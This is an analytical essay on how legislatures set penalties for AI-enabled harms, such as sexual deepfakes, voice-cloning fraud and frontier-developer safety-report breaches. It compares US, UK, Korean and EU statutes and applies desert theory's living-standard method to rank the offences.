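# Setting Coherent Legal Penalties for AI Harms, from Deepfakes to Catastrophic Risk

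## Current penalties for AI harms and what a coherent scale requires

Legal penalties for AI harms are the prison terms, fines and other sanctions that legislatures attach to wrongs people commit with AI, and to breaches of safety rules by the companies that build it. Most penalties written specifically for AI date from 2024 or later, and legislatures adopted them one at a time, often soon after a scandal. Statutes that long predate AI cover much of the rest. No one set all these penalties together, and a person who knows exactly how serious two of these wrongs are cannot reliably predict which carries the heavier penalty, or by how much. A coherent scale would usually make that prediction possible.

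A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered intimate image of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, used AI to make pornographic videos of a woman he was harassing and sent them to her co-workers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

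David Sanchez, of Florida, is serving 47 months in prison for AI-assisted fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). To convince the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that a popular online streamer had agreed to promote it, he opened accounts that looked like the streamer's, signed agreements in the streamer's name and sent a recording in an AI copy of the streamer's voice. The organisers transferred about $260,000 to him.

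A catastrophic-risk violation is a breach of a rule meant to prevent very large AI harms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines these as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The rules bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Suppose such a company tests a new model before release, finds that it gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and leaves this out of the safety report it has to publish. Nobody has been hurt, and perhaps nobody will be, but the people who might have stopped the release or prepared for it do not know about the finding.

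### Kinds of penalty

A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes, must prove beyond reasonable doubt, and can punish with prison. A conviction leaves a record and carries public condemnation. A civil penalty is money that a regulator or government lawyer seeks from someone for breaking a rule. In American courts, the government usually has to show only that the defendant more likely than not broke the rule, and the defendant does not risk prison or a criminal record.

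The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the main US federal law on sexual deepfakes, contains both criminal and civil penalties. A person who publishes such an image commits a crime and can go to prison. A website or app that hosts user content must take an image down within 48 hours of a request from the person depicted. If it doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can bring a civil case against it under rules against unfair and deceptive business practices.

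The statutory maximum is the highest penalty a law allows for an offence, and it is usually well above the sentence a judge imposes. News reports often quote the maximum because it is the only number available on the day of the arrest, and this makes penalties look harsher and more uneven than they are. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, not to wire fraud, which seems the more obvious charge and has a maximum of 20 years. Federal law adds a fixed two years for aggravated identity theft to any other sentence, so 24 of his 47 months followed automatically from that plea and the judge chose the other 23. Neither offence has AI as an element, so a fraudster who had imitated the streamer's voice without AI could have faced the same two charges.

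Fines on companies can be per-violation, with a fixed ceiling for each breach, or turnover-based, with a ceiling set as a share of annual revenue. The total for a per-violation fine depends on how a court counts breaches, which can matter more than the ceiling. A safety report that omits dangerous test results might count as one violation, one for each result omitted, or one for each day the report stays uncorrected. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a 3 percent ceiling is $300 million, while a $1 million ceiling is 0.01 percent of revenue.

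### The penalties on the books

The California and New York amounts in the table below come from Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group. The table shows the RAISE Act as amended at its signing in December 2025, when the governor's changes brought it close to California's law. The EU figures come from the regulation as adopted in 2024.

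| Law | Conduct | Highest penalty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Publishing an intimate image of an adult, real or forged | 2 years | Criminal |
| | Publishing an intimate image of a minor, real or forged | 3 years | Criminal |
| | Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years (adult), 3 years (minor) | Criminal |
| | Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months (adult), 30 months (minor) | Criminal |
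| US wire fraud statute | Any scheme to defraud that uses electronic communications | 20 years; 30 if it affects a financial institution | Criminal |
| England and Wales, Sexual Offences Act 2003 as amended | Sharing an intimate image, real or faked, without consent | 6 months; 2 years if done to cause distress or for sexual gratification | Criminal |
| South Korea, sexual crimes act as amended in 2024 | Making or distributing a sexual deepfake | 7 years or 50 million won | Criminal |
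| | Possessing, buying or watching one | 3 years or 30 million won | Criminal |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Failure by a large frontier developer to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Civil |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Civil |
| | Missing or false ownership filings | $1,000 a day | Civil |
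| EU AI Act (2024) | Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Administrative |
| | Most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Administrative |
| | Giving authorities false information | €7.5 million or 1% | Administrative |

The offences in the table differ more than they appear to. The American deepfake offence covers only publishing and threatening to publish, so someone who makes a forged image and keeps it private commits no crime under the Act. In South Korea, that person could get seven years in prison for making the image, and someone who viewed it could get three. The U.S. Congress also defined a "digital forgery" as an image that a reasonable person, looking at it as a whole, could not tell from an authentic one, which excludes cartoons and clumsy composites, however humiliating.

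For an adult victim, prosecutors must also prove the elements listed in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal summary by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress: the defendant published the forgery knowingly and without the person's consent, it showed nothing the person had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, it was not a matter of public concern, and the defendant either meant to cause harm or did cause it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. For a minor, prosecutors don't have to prove lack of consent or harm, but they must show an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Congress did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could read it to exclude an image sent privately to one other person. On that reading, sending a forged image of a woman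 only to her employer would fall outside the publication offence, though it might harm her more than posting it on an obscure website.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's three-year maximum for images of minors applies only to material that older statutes don't already treat as child pornography or as an obscene depiction of child sexual abuse, such as a nude forgery of a teenager that falls short of those definitions. It is therefore not directly comparable to the 168 months that a federal court gave Austin Pittman, another Ohio man, for two child pornography crimes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI* describes conduct that included turning photographs and videos of real children he had access to into sexual material. Pittman had also distributed real child abuse material, so his sentence doesn't show what he would have received for the AI images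 alone.

Besides any prison sentence, the Act requires a court that convicts someone of publishing an image to order restitution to the victim and forfeiture of the material, any proceeds, and personal property used in the offence. That property would ordinarily include the phone or computer.

### The first conviction, and the missing guideline

Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, and the federal prosecutor believed this was the first conviction under the Act in the country. From December 2024 to June 2025, he had sent at least six women harassing messages with real and AI-generated nude images of them. He threatened rape and mentioned the women's home addresses. He also threatened to circulate explicit images he had made of some of the women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs of themselves. He put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos, and he posted more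 than 700 images of real victims and animated figures to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. The U.S. Department of Justice counted more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and over 100 web-based models he could access from it.

*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a federal court sentenced Strahler to 15 years on 8 September 2026. He pleaded guilty to three crimes: cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. Only the last comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and it could have added at most two years for a forgery of an adult or three for one of a minor. The child obscenity offence carries five to twenty years by itself and could account for the whole sentence. The forgery offence could also reach only the last few weeks of Strahler's campaign, which ended in June, because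 the Act's criminal provisions took effect when the president signed it on 19 May 2025. Until courts sentence some people for the forgery offence alone, the case will remain close to useless as evidence of what a court thinks a sexual deepfake deserves.

Federal judges use guidelines to choose a sentence within the limits set by statute. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, publishes these guidelines, which assign each offence a starting level and raise or lower it for the facts of the case. The final level and the defendant's criminal record together determine a range in months. The range is advisory, but judges have to calculate it, and doing so tends to bring sentences closer to it.

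The U.S. Sentencing Commission came close to writing the TAKE IT DOWN Act into this system. Its *Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments Published December 2025* (2025) included a response to the Act, among several pieces of recent legislation, and invited comments until February. According to CyberScoop's *U.S. Sentencing Commission seeks input on criminal penalties for deepfakes*, the Commission asked whether to class the offence with harassment, blackmail or sending obscene material to minors. The existing guidelines for these offences start at different ranges for a first offender, before any adjustment: 10 to 16 months for threatening or harassing communications (0 to 6 for certain harassing calls that involve no threat of injury), 4 to 10 months for blackmail and 6 to 12 months for obscenity.

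The Commission then adopted none of them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, assign guidelines to two other new federal offences, one about selling Americans' personal data to foreign adversaries and one about foreign officials who demand bribes, but not to the deepfake offence. Under the general rule for such gaps, the judge applies the guideline for the most similar offence or, if none is similar enough, sentences on the broad statutory factors alone. Each sentencing judge must therefore answer the question that the Commission put to the public, and two judges could answer it differently for identical conduct without either making an error.

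Fraud is at the other extreme. Its guideline has a long table that raises the offence level with the money lost, and the same round of amendments adjusted the table for inflation. Resch's *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, a review of the amendments for defence-side readers, gives some of the new thresholds: a loss above $9,000 adds two levels, one above $150,000 adds eight, and one above $750 million adds thirty. Resch considers the table's steep rise unfair to poor defendants whose offences involve small sums. Still, a judge sentencing a voice-cloning fraud can draw on decades of graded comparisons, which is more guidance than the two-year maximum and the analogy available for a sexual deepfake.

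### Four tests of coherence

If we could agree on how serious each wrong is, considering both the harm and the offender's state of mind, we could say exactly what a coherent scale of penalties must do. That agreement is a lot to assume, but given it, a coherent scale would have to pass four tests. A set of penalties can pass some of them and fail others.

*Rank.* A more serious wrong should get a heavier penalty than a less serious one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act meets this requirement in one respect. Its maximum prison term is three years for publishing an intimate image of a child and two years for publishing one of an adult, which fits the common view that the first offence is worse. Rank is the central part of what criminal theorists call ordinal proportionality, the requirement that penalties follow the relative seriousness of offences.

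*Parity* requires equal penalties for equally serious wrongs, whether or not the offender used AI. An AI offence can still carry a heavier penalty, provided the increase doesn't rest on the use of AI alone. If a cloned voice lets a fraudster reach a thousand victims where a telephone would have reached ten, the AI fraud is the more serious wrong, and the rank test already requires a heavier penalty. Anyone who defends an AI-specific increase must therefore explain what the AI added to the harm or the blame.

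Spacing means that the gaps between penalties reflect the gaps between wrongs. If three offences have a seriousness of 2, 4 and 10 on some agreed measure, maximum sentences of 12, 24 and 26 months rank them correctly but space them incorrectly, because the small step from 2 to 4 adds a year and the large step from 4 to 10 adds only two months.

Spacing is harder to apply than rank because it requires measuring the seriousness of offences as well as ordering them, and because the gaps between penalties need not be in simple proportion to the gaps in seriousness. Under the fraud guideline, a first offender starts from a range of 18 to 24 months if victims lost just over $150,000, and 210 to 262 months if they lost just over $750 million. The loss is 5,000 times as large, and the sentence is about eleven times as long. This compression may be sensible, since a prison term 5,000 times as long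 would exceed a human lifetime, but it is a choice, and a coherent scale would compress sentences for other offences to roughly the same degree.

*Increment.* Each further step in harm should increase the offender's penalty. This test applies to a single offender partway through a course of conduct, whereas rank compares finished offences of different kinds. A man who has already published forged images of six women should face a higher penalty if he publishes images of a seventh. Charging a separate count for each victim helps: six counts at two years each would allow twelve years if a court ordered him to serve them consecutively, and a seventh would allow fourteen. But the guidelines can remove this increase. As Resch explains the new rule for crimes with separate victims, such as assault and sexual abuse, two counts add two offence levels, three add three, four or five add four, and six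 or more add five. The recommended range therefore stops rising after the sixth victim. It is unclear whether courts will apply that rule to sexual deepfakes, since the offence has no guideline of its own. If they do, the range will stop rising at a scale of offending that image generators make easy to reach.

The statutes on catastrophic risk do worse on this test. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The amount is supposed to vary with severity, but only up to that cap, so a violation that put 60 people at risk of death has the same maximum penalty as one that put 60 million at risk. New York's cap is higher for later violations, but it doesn't rise with the size of the danger.

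All four tests concern how penalties relate to one another. Multiplying every number in the table by ten would not change the results, though nearly everyone would find a 20-year sentence for a single forged image absurd. A coherent scale can therefore still set penalties that are too harsh or too lenient in themselves, which is a question of cardinal proportionality.

The results of these tests also depend on whether they use maximum or imposed sentences. Maximum sentences are easy to find, and legislatures vote on them directly. Imposed sentences are closer to what offenders experience, but they also reflect plea bargains, criminal records and the defendant's other conduct, as the Strahler case shows. Comparing the maximum for one offence with the typical sentence for another is meaningless, and is probably the most common mistake in public argument about the subject.

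The tests also do not apply straightforwardly across borders. Coherence is a property of a single legal system, whose penalties are all set on behalf of the same public, so South Korea's seven years and England's two for much the same conduct do not make either country's law incoherent. The difference does show that legislatures can set very different penalties for the same wrong, which should lower anyone's confidence that a given number is the right one.

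### Three apparent anomalies

The oddest entry in the table is a small difference in the penalties Congress set for threatening to post nude images. A man who threatens to post a real nude photograph of his former girlfriend faces up to two years in prison, but if the image is forged, the maximum is 18 months. If he posts the image, the maximum is two years in both cases. For images of minors, the maximum for a threat is 36 months if the image is real and 30 months if it is forged.

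The Act's lighter penalty for threats that use a forgery instead of a real image looks like a plain failure of parity. Unusually, it is the use of AI that lowers the penalty, and neither the defendant's identity nor the stage of the harm explains the difference. One possible reason is that a victim can at least deny a forgery, whereas a real image exposes something true. But that reason applies just as well after publication, where the Act does not reduce the penalty for forgeries. Forgery threats can also reach more victims, because a blackmailer has to get hold of a real photograph to threaten its release but needs only a picture of almost anyone's face to make a forgery. Strahler's demands to his victims' mothers were threats to use forgeries.

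The maximum sentence for wire fraud is ten times that for publishing an intimate image of an adult. Much of the gap comes from the breadth of the fraud statute, rather than from a judgment that taking someone's money is far worse than showing their colleagues a forged sex video of them. The same maximum has to cover a con artist who takes $500 and a financier who ruins thousands of pensioners, so Congress set it for the financier and left the grading to judges and guidelines. The deepfake offence covers a much narrower range of conduct.

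Breadth does not explain everything, though. Sanchez received 47 months for a fraud of about $260,000, nearly twice the longest term a court could impose for publishing a forged sexual image of an adult, however damaging, if that was the only offence. Part of his sentence was for identity theft. Using another person's identity in the course of certain felonies carries a mandatory two years, while two years is the maximum for using another person's face and body in a pornographic forgery, which quite possibly brings no prison time at all. This seems hard to accept unless one thinks financial loss is generally worse than sexual humiliation.

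Critics of the new laws are most struck that an 18-year-old can go to prison for posting one forged image of a classmate, while a company worth billions that hides evidence that its model could help kill thousands of people faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. SB 53's penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, equivalent to less than $100 for someone earning $50,000 a year.

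Part of this difference is an illusion, because the two laws deal with different defendants. A company cannot be imprisoned, and the law can take little from it besides money and its permission to operate. The absence of a prison term for the company is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how seriously California regards the conduct. A civil penalty is also easier to win. Prosecutors who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what a large organisation knew might bring few cases, so a smaller penalty that the state can impose may be more effective than a severe one that goes unused.

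The two cases also differ in whether the harm has already happened. By the time a prosecutor charges the teenager, a particular person has been injured, while the company has created or hidden a danger that may never cause harm. Criminal law has usually punished creating a risk less than causing harm, which is why drunk driving carries a lower penalty than killing someone while driving drunk. If the company's model did contribute to a massacre, the company would also face homicide law, negligence suits and regulators in several countries, all of them more serious for it than SB 53. The $1 million penalty is for breaking a disclosure rule, and it would be fairer to compare it with the penalties for other disclosure offences.

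Even that fairer comparison leaves much unexplained. A million dollars is a small penalty for this sort of defendant by any comparison. Punishment also does the least good after disasters on the scale the statute describes, because the company may be bankrupt and no sum would cover the loss. And although a company cannot be imprisoned, the people who run it can, yet SB 53 contains no criminal penalty for an executive who knowingly approves a false safety report. Federal law has long had such a penalty for other business records. As the U.S. Sentencing Commission notes in explaining its amendment on data brokers, anyone who wilfully makes a false entry in certain reports or accounts of a company subject to the Federal Trade Commission Act can go to prison for up to three years.

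## Ranking offences by what offenders deserve

A legislature can pass the rank test only if it knows which of two wrongs is more serious. Retributivists, who think punishment should depend on what an offender deserves for the wrong itself, have studied this problem in the most detail. Their oldest answer, an eye for an eye, does not help with AI offences. For example, nobody proposes that a court punish a man for forging a nude image by publishing a forged nude image of him. Modern retributivists, often called desert theorists, require only that worse wrongs receive heavier punishments.

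This version caught on quickly, according to *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* by Andrew von Hirsch, who did much to develop the theory. Until the mid-1970s, English-language writers on sentencing mostly ignored desert or dismissed it as vindictive and obsolete. Desert theory then influenced sentencing reforms in Minnesota, Oregon, England, Finland and Sweden.

### Punishment as blame

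The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in a 1965 essay, *The Expressive Function of Punishment*, that punishment differs from other unpleasant things a state does to people because it condemns them. Von Hirsch illustrates this by comparing a fine with a tax. Both take money, but only the fine conveys that the person did something wrong.

In von Hirsch's account, this blame, which he calls censure, serves two purposes unrelated to preventing crime. It acknowledges to victims that someone violated their rights. It also treats the offender as a person who can understand moral criticism and might respond with remorse or argue that the conduct was not wrong. A state that restrained and frightened people without blaming them would be treating them like dangerous animals.

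Proportionality follows fairly directly from this. If a heavier punishment conveys more blame, then punishing one offence more heavily than another amounts to declaring it worse. If it is not worse, the offender receives more blame than the conduct deserves, which is unfair even if it reduces crime. If a country's courts usually give four years for a voice-cloning fraud and six months for a sexual deepfake, they are declaring the fraud far more blameworthy, whether or not any judge means to.

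Blame alone doesn't explain why a state should send anyone to prison, since a judge could just read out a condemnation. Von Hirsch answers that people are moral but fallible. The condemnation gives them a moral reason to obey the law, and the prison term adds a practical one for when they are tempted. The British philosopher R. A. Duff gives the hardship a larger role. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), he describes punishment as a kind of secular penance that makes offenders attend to what they did and gives their apology some weight. The disagreement affects how low penalties could go. A legislature that followed von Hirsch could cut every sentence substantially and still convey the same blame, while one that followed Duff would have to keep each penalty burdensome enough to work as an apology for that wrong.

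The censure account also makes the choice between criminal and civil penalties more important than the amounts suggest. Even before considering the maximum penalty, a desert theorist would infer that California takes a fairly mild view of violating SB 53, because it made the penalty civil.

### The living-standard method

Desert theorists usually judge the seriousness of an offence by its harm, including the risk of harm, and by the offender's culpability, meaning how much the offender is to blame. Criminal law already roughly ranks culpability, from acting on purpose, through acting knowingly or recklessly, down to carelessness. Ranking harms is more difficult because offences such as theft and invasion of privacy damage different things.

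In 1991, von Hirsch and the Swedish legal scholar Nils Jareborg proposed comparing such harms by their effect on the victim's standard of living, by which they meant not only income but all the means and capabilities that ordinarily help a person live well. They took the idea from the economist Amartya Sen. Burton (2007), in *Criminalisation*, sets out their procedure and applies it to photographs taken without consent, the closest application to sexual deepfakes among the studies considered here.

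The user of the method first identifies which of four interests the offence affects: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, and privacy and autonomy. For each affected interest, the user then estimates how far the offence would set back a typical victim, neither unusually fragile nor unusually resilient. There are four levels of setback, each corresponding to a numbered grade of harm, with lower numbers for worse harms.

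| What the offence damages | Level | Grade of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with basic physical and mental functions | 1. Subsistence | I. Grave |
| A minimum of comfort and dignity | 2. Minimal well-being | II. Serious |
| An adequate degree of comfort and dignity | 3. Adequate well-being | III. Upper-intermediate |
| Quality of life significantly above adequate | 4. Enhanced well-being | IV. Lower-intermediate |
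| Little or nothing, by these measures | None | V. Lesser |

Von Hirsch and Jareborg judged a crime's effect over about a year by imagining how the victim would answer "How has your year been?" They chose a year because most crimes would seem too serious over a day and negligible over a decade. They used only four levels because they could tell four apart, while a hundred would have implied more precision than anyone's judgement has. They also ruled out level 1 for humiliation and loss of privacy, reasoning that people can survive without dignity or privacy.

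By their own ratings, an assault that leaves bruises and cuts but does not put the victim in hospital might not reach even level 4 after a year. For privacy, they put an ordinary burglary at level 4 and one in which the burglar ransacks the home at level 2. They also put rape at level 2, for humiliation. Rape and ransacking are still not equally serious, because each rating covers a single interest and rape also attacks the victim's body and autonomy. Judging the whole offence requires combining the ratings, and the method gives only loose guidance on how to do that.

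The last step is to account for culpability. Suppose one man posts a forged sexual video of a woman to get her dismissed, and another reposts it without caring whether she agreed to it. If both posts do the same damage, they get the same harm grade, but the second man deserves less punishment. It is harder to say whether a reckless offence with grade II harm outranks a deliberate one with grade III harm. Von Hirsch concedes that theorists have not worked out culpability in much detail. In *Harm*, a review of research on the harms of crime, Paoli and Greenfield find legal scholars divided over whether harm or culpability should carry more weight.

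### Three offences on the scale

Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of one adult, a colleague, and posts it where her employer and family can find it. She typically suffers no physical injury and keeps her job, so the relevant interests are freedom from humiliation, and privacy and autonomy. Burton used the example of a person secretly photographing a housemate in the shower, and rated it level 4. Burton thought posting such a picture online might raise the harm to level 3 or even 2, but settled on a milder rating because of the one-year view.

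For a published deepfake, that seems too mild. The one-year view supports a lenient rating only if most of the distress passes within the year, but strangers can copy and repost an image for much longer. A woman who spends the year wondering which colleagues have seen the video, and asking one website after another to remove it, has lost part of an adequate life. Level 3 seems right for the typical case. Level 2, the rating for the humiliation of rape, seems too high, though perhaps not for a campaign like Strahler's.

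Whether the video is real or fake matters less than one might expect. A fake invades the victim's privacy less than a real photograph would, because it reveals nothing true about her body. But her humiliation depends on what viewers see and imagine, and she has equally lost the choice of whether to appear in pornography.

Burton's results also make the method look less precise than it is. Burton rated four kinds of photograph, including one of a child playing in a public park, all at level 4. But Burton reasoned that the park photograph would not affect the child's living standard. If so, it belongs in grade V and the shower photograph in grade IV.

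Suppose a fraudster uses a copy of a grandson's voice to take $150,000 from his retired grandmother, all of her savings. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026), a magistrate's draft for a Council of Europe working group, describes similar frauds in Italy, where criminals sent voice messages imitating distressed children or grandchildren to obtain bank details and one-time codes. If the woman owns her home and has a state pension, she falls from an adequate standard of living to a minimal one, and the material harm is at level 3. If the savings paid for her rent or care, it is at level 2. Many victims also feel humiliated at having believed the voice, which might add a separate level 4 harm.

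Her rating depends on who counts as the typical victim. The typical victim of a $150,000 fraud may be someone of working age who can earn some of the money back, so the harm could be a level lower. If the offence is defined as taking a pensioner's savings, the typical victim can't earn them back. The narrower description seems fairer when the offender picked her because she was old, and that choice also makes him more culpable. The one-year view overstates the harm of passing shocks, but here it understates the harm, because it treats losing a comfortable old age as no worse than losing a comfortable year.

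So the deepfake and the pensioner scam belong in the same grade or neighbouring ones, with the scam perhaps slightly more serious. This ranking does not support the tenfold gap between the maximum American penalties for the two offences.

The same $150,000 taken from a large firm is harder to rate, because von Hirsch and Jareborg considered only individual victims. *A Framework to Assess the Harms of Crimes* (Greenfield and Paoli, 2013) extended the method to organisations by replacing the standard of living with the organisation's capacity to carry out its mission. The worst harms threaten the organisation's viability, and the mildest barely affect its work. For a large firm, losing $150,000 is in the mildest category. The engineering company Arup lost more than $25 million when an employee made transfers after a video conference with AI imitations of senior executives. Even that loss would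 be hard to rate as severe for a business of Arup's size.

The firm's and the pensioner's ratings come from different scales, so they don't establish that the firm suffered less. Greenfield and Paoli warn that damage to a person's living standard and damage to a firm's mission are not readily comparable. But they also accept that individuals ultimately bear most of an organisation's losses, as shareholders, employees or taxpayers. Divided among 100,000 shareholders, $150,000 comes to $1.50 each, which is a lesser harm than the pensioner's by any measure. The employee who approved the transfer may well suffer more than all of the shareholders.

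If the offenders are equally culpable, then, the pensioner scam is the more serious wrong, even though the sums are identical. The loss table in the American fraud guideline doesn't reflect that difference because it counts dollars. The guidelines use separate adjustments for facts such as a vulnerable victim.

### Counting many victims

The living-standard method grades the harm to one typical person. One death is enough for grade I, so an offence that kills one person gets the same grade as one that kills 50,000. Greenfield and Paoli have the same difficulty when they compare whole criminal activities. They cannot say whether an activity that causes ten low-priority harms, five medium and one high is better or worse overall than one that causes twelve low, four medium and two high.

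Courts could usually work around this because each additional victim took an offender time and effort. With an image generator or a voice-cloning system, a single instruction can produce a thousand victims. Ranking that offence requires a rule for counting victims, and different rules give very different results. Suppose that publishing a sexual deepfake of one person has a harm of 3 and killing one person has a harm of 100. These numbers are arbitrary, since the method grades harms but doesn't quantify them.

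| Rule for counting deepfake victims | 1 victim | 1,000 victims | 1,000,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add every harm | 3 | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Multiply by the square root of the number of victims | 3 | 95 | 3,000 |
| Add 3 for each tenfold increase | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Add harms up to a ceiling of 30 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Count only the worst single harm | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Simple addition has the advantage of counting every victim equally, but it also implies that forging images of 34 people is worse than killing someone, which hardly anyone believes. Lowering the figure from 3 to 0.01 would only postpone the problem, because an offender with an image generator would still rank above a killer after 10,000 victims.

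Counting only the worst single harm is closest to von Hirsch and Jareborg's own method. Under this rule, forging images of 1,000 people is no more serious than forging an image of one, so the scale fails the increment test completely. The rule also fits badly with the idea of censure, since 999 victims get no acknowledgement that they were wronged. Courts could partly fix this by convicting the offender separately for each victim and letting the sentences run at the same time. Every victim would then be acknowledged, though the time in prison would stay the same.

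Rules under which each further victim adds less can avoid both results, but the outcome depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With the square root, a thousand deepfakes come just below one killing and a million come far above it. With a fixed addition for each tenfold increase, no offender could find enough victims to reach 100. Desert theorists can give a reason for some flattening. A person who makes one decision that harms a thousand people has not made a thousand wicked decisions, so culpability grows more slowly than harm. That reason has some force for an offender who never thought about numbers, but having an efficient tool is little excuse for someone who knowingly targets a thousand people.

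A ceiling instead reflects the view of some moral philosophers that lesser harms can together outweigh a graver one only if they are reasonably close to it in gravity. Many broken legs might outweigh a lost limb, but no number of headaches could outweigh a death. On that view, enough deepfakes could move an offence up a grade, but no number would make it rank above a killing. The drawback is that an offender who has reached the ceiling can add victims without facing a higher penalty. A penalty that rises slowly with the number of victims but stays below the ceiling avoids this, and seems the most defensible choice for harms to dignity. Deaths need no ceiling because no individual harm is graver, so 60,000 deaths can count for far more than 60.

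Many small thefts by one offender need different treatment. Suppose an automated scam takes $3 from each of a million people. Every loss is in grade V, so a rule that starts from the harm to one victim and makes the total rise more slowly than the number of victims will make the offence look trivial, although the offender has $3 million. Paoli and Greenfield discuss a related problem, accumulative harm, in which an act does noticeable damage only in combination with similar acts. For example, thousands of value-added tax frauds might close a hospital, though a single one would not. Blame is usually hard to assign in such cases because each offender contributed so little, but in an automated scam one person is responsible for all million thefts. It makes sense to add up the money in full, then separately assess how badly the worst-hit victims suffered.

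### Grading by the interest the law protects

The living-standard method applies only to offences with an identifiable victim. Danish police identified a man who sold AI-generated child sexual abuse material by subscription, in a case that Peralta Gutiérrez describes as involving tens of thousands of synthetic images. The method cannot be applied to any such image that depicts no real child.

Lawyers in much of continental Europe start instead with the legal interest that an offence protects, which German lawyers call the *Rechtsgut*. This interest can be individual, such as life, property or sexual self-determination, or public, such as honest elections or working courts. A legislature can therefore treat wholly synthetic abuse material as an attack on the protection of children in general. Paoli and Greenfield consider the *Rechtsgut* slightly different from harm but equivalent in function.

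How a legislature classifies the interest an offence harms can affect the penalty, because lawmakers tend to compare an offence with nearby offences in the code. They would probably compare a sexual deepfake with insult and defamation if they classed it as an attack on honour, but with voyeurism and sexual assault if they classed it as an attack on sexual integrity. In Almendralejo, Spain, minors used an AI application to "undress" photographs of girls and shared the results. The courts convicted them, but Peralta Gutiérrez reports that the case raised difficulties about whether synthetic nudes fit existing definitions of pornography.

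European governments seem more comfortable with the sexual classification. Of 16 states that answered a Council of Europe questionnaire in January 2026, 12 wanted a possible international instrument to cover non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and eight wanted it to cover deepfakes that seriously harm someone's honour, reputation or image. One delegation thought the honour category was broad enough to threaten free expression. The states were answering a question about scope rather than punishment, so this is only weak evidence of how serious they think each wrong is.

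Naming the protected interest does not establish how seriously an offence violates it. An unwanted touch and a rape both violate sexual self-determination, but no one would punish them alike. A legislature needs to identify the protected interest to know what kind of wrong it is dealing with, and then use something like the living-standard levels to grade offences within that kind. Swedish law leaves room for this approach. Asp and von Hirsch (1999) explain in *Straffvärde* that the Swedish criminal code requires courts to set punishment by an offence's "penal value", which in principle means its seriousness.

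### An order without an anchor

People can agree that armed robbery is serious without knowing whether a robber deserves two years in prison or three. Critics take this as evidence that desert is too vague to guide sentencing. Von Hirsch accepts the observation but argues that desert gives firm guidance on how severely to punish offences relative to one another (ordinal proportionality), and much less on how severe the whole scale should be. The amount of punishment that conveys a given amount of blame is partly a convention. If a country halved every sentence, the shorter sentences would come to convey as much blame as the old ones did.

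He thinks there are limits to where the convention can set penalties. As penalties rise, the threat outweighs the moral appeal, until the law treats people, in a phrase he borrows from Hegel, like a dog faced with a raised stick. This is a reason for moderation, but it does not determine a specific penalty. If a sexual deepfake and a pensioner scam belong in the same grade, desert theorists will want comparable penalties for them, and a legislature could achieve that by raising the penalty for the deepfake or lowering the penalty for the scam.

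Legislatures find it easier to raise penalties than to lower them, and some critics blame desert theory for the growth in sentences since the 1970s. Von Hirsch replies that places that explicitly adopted the theory have been relatively lenient. He points to Minnesota and Oregon, whose guidelines were well below American norms, and to Finland and Sweden, which also kept punishment moderate. He regards mandatory sentences as the real departure from desert, because they single out one category of offence without considering how it compares with others. The fixed two-year sentence for aggravated identity theft is a good example.

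### Disagreement about seriousness

The American legal scholar Alice Ristroph argued in *Desert, Democracy, and Sentencing Reform* (2006) that the concept of desert is elastic, so it accommodates ever longer sentences, and opaque, so prejudice can pass for a judgement about what someone deserves.

The living-standard method is open to the first charge, because a sexual deepfake can be rated level 4, 3 or 2 depending on how long one expects the distress to last. The list of interests is also unsettled. Burton admits that it rests on von Hirsch and Jareborg's impressions of what the law usually protects, and the legal scholar Mirko Bagaric objects that no moral theory supports it. Greenfield and Paoli revised the list by adding reputation as a separate interest and moving humiliation under psychological harm, and either change could alter a deepfake's rating.

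Courts don't seem to follow a shared measure of seriousness either. Paoli and Greenfield cite two studies from the 1990s that compared the seriousness of assaults with the criminal justice system's response. One measured seriousness by lawyers' assessments and the other by medical scores for injuries, and neither found a linear relationship.

Still, the method is a reasonable answer to the charge of opacity. A legislator who rates a deepfake at level 4 has to assume that the typical victim mostly recovers within a year, and researchers can check that assumption by following victims. They have no similar way to check a feeling that two years is about right, since public surveys mainly show how many people share it. The method does less to limit elasticity, because after each new scandal a legislature can picture a slightly worse typical case and move the offence up a level.

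### Desert as an outer limit

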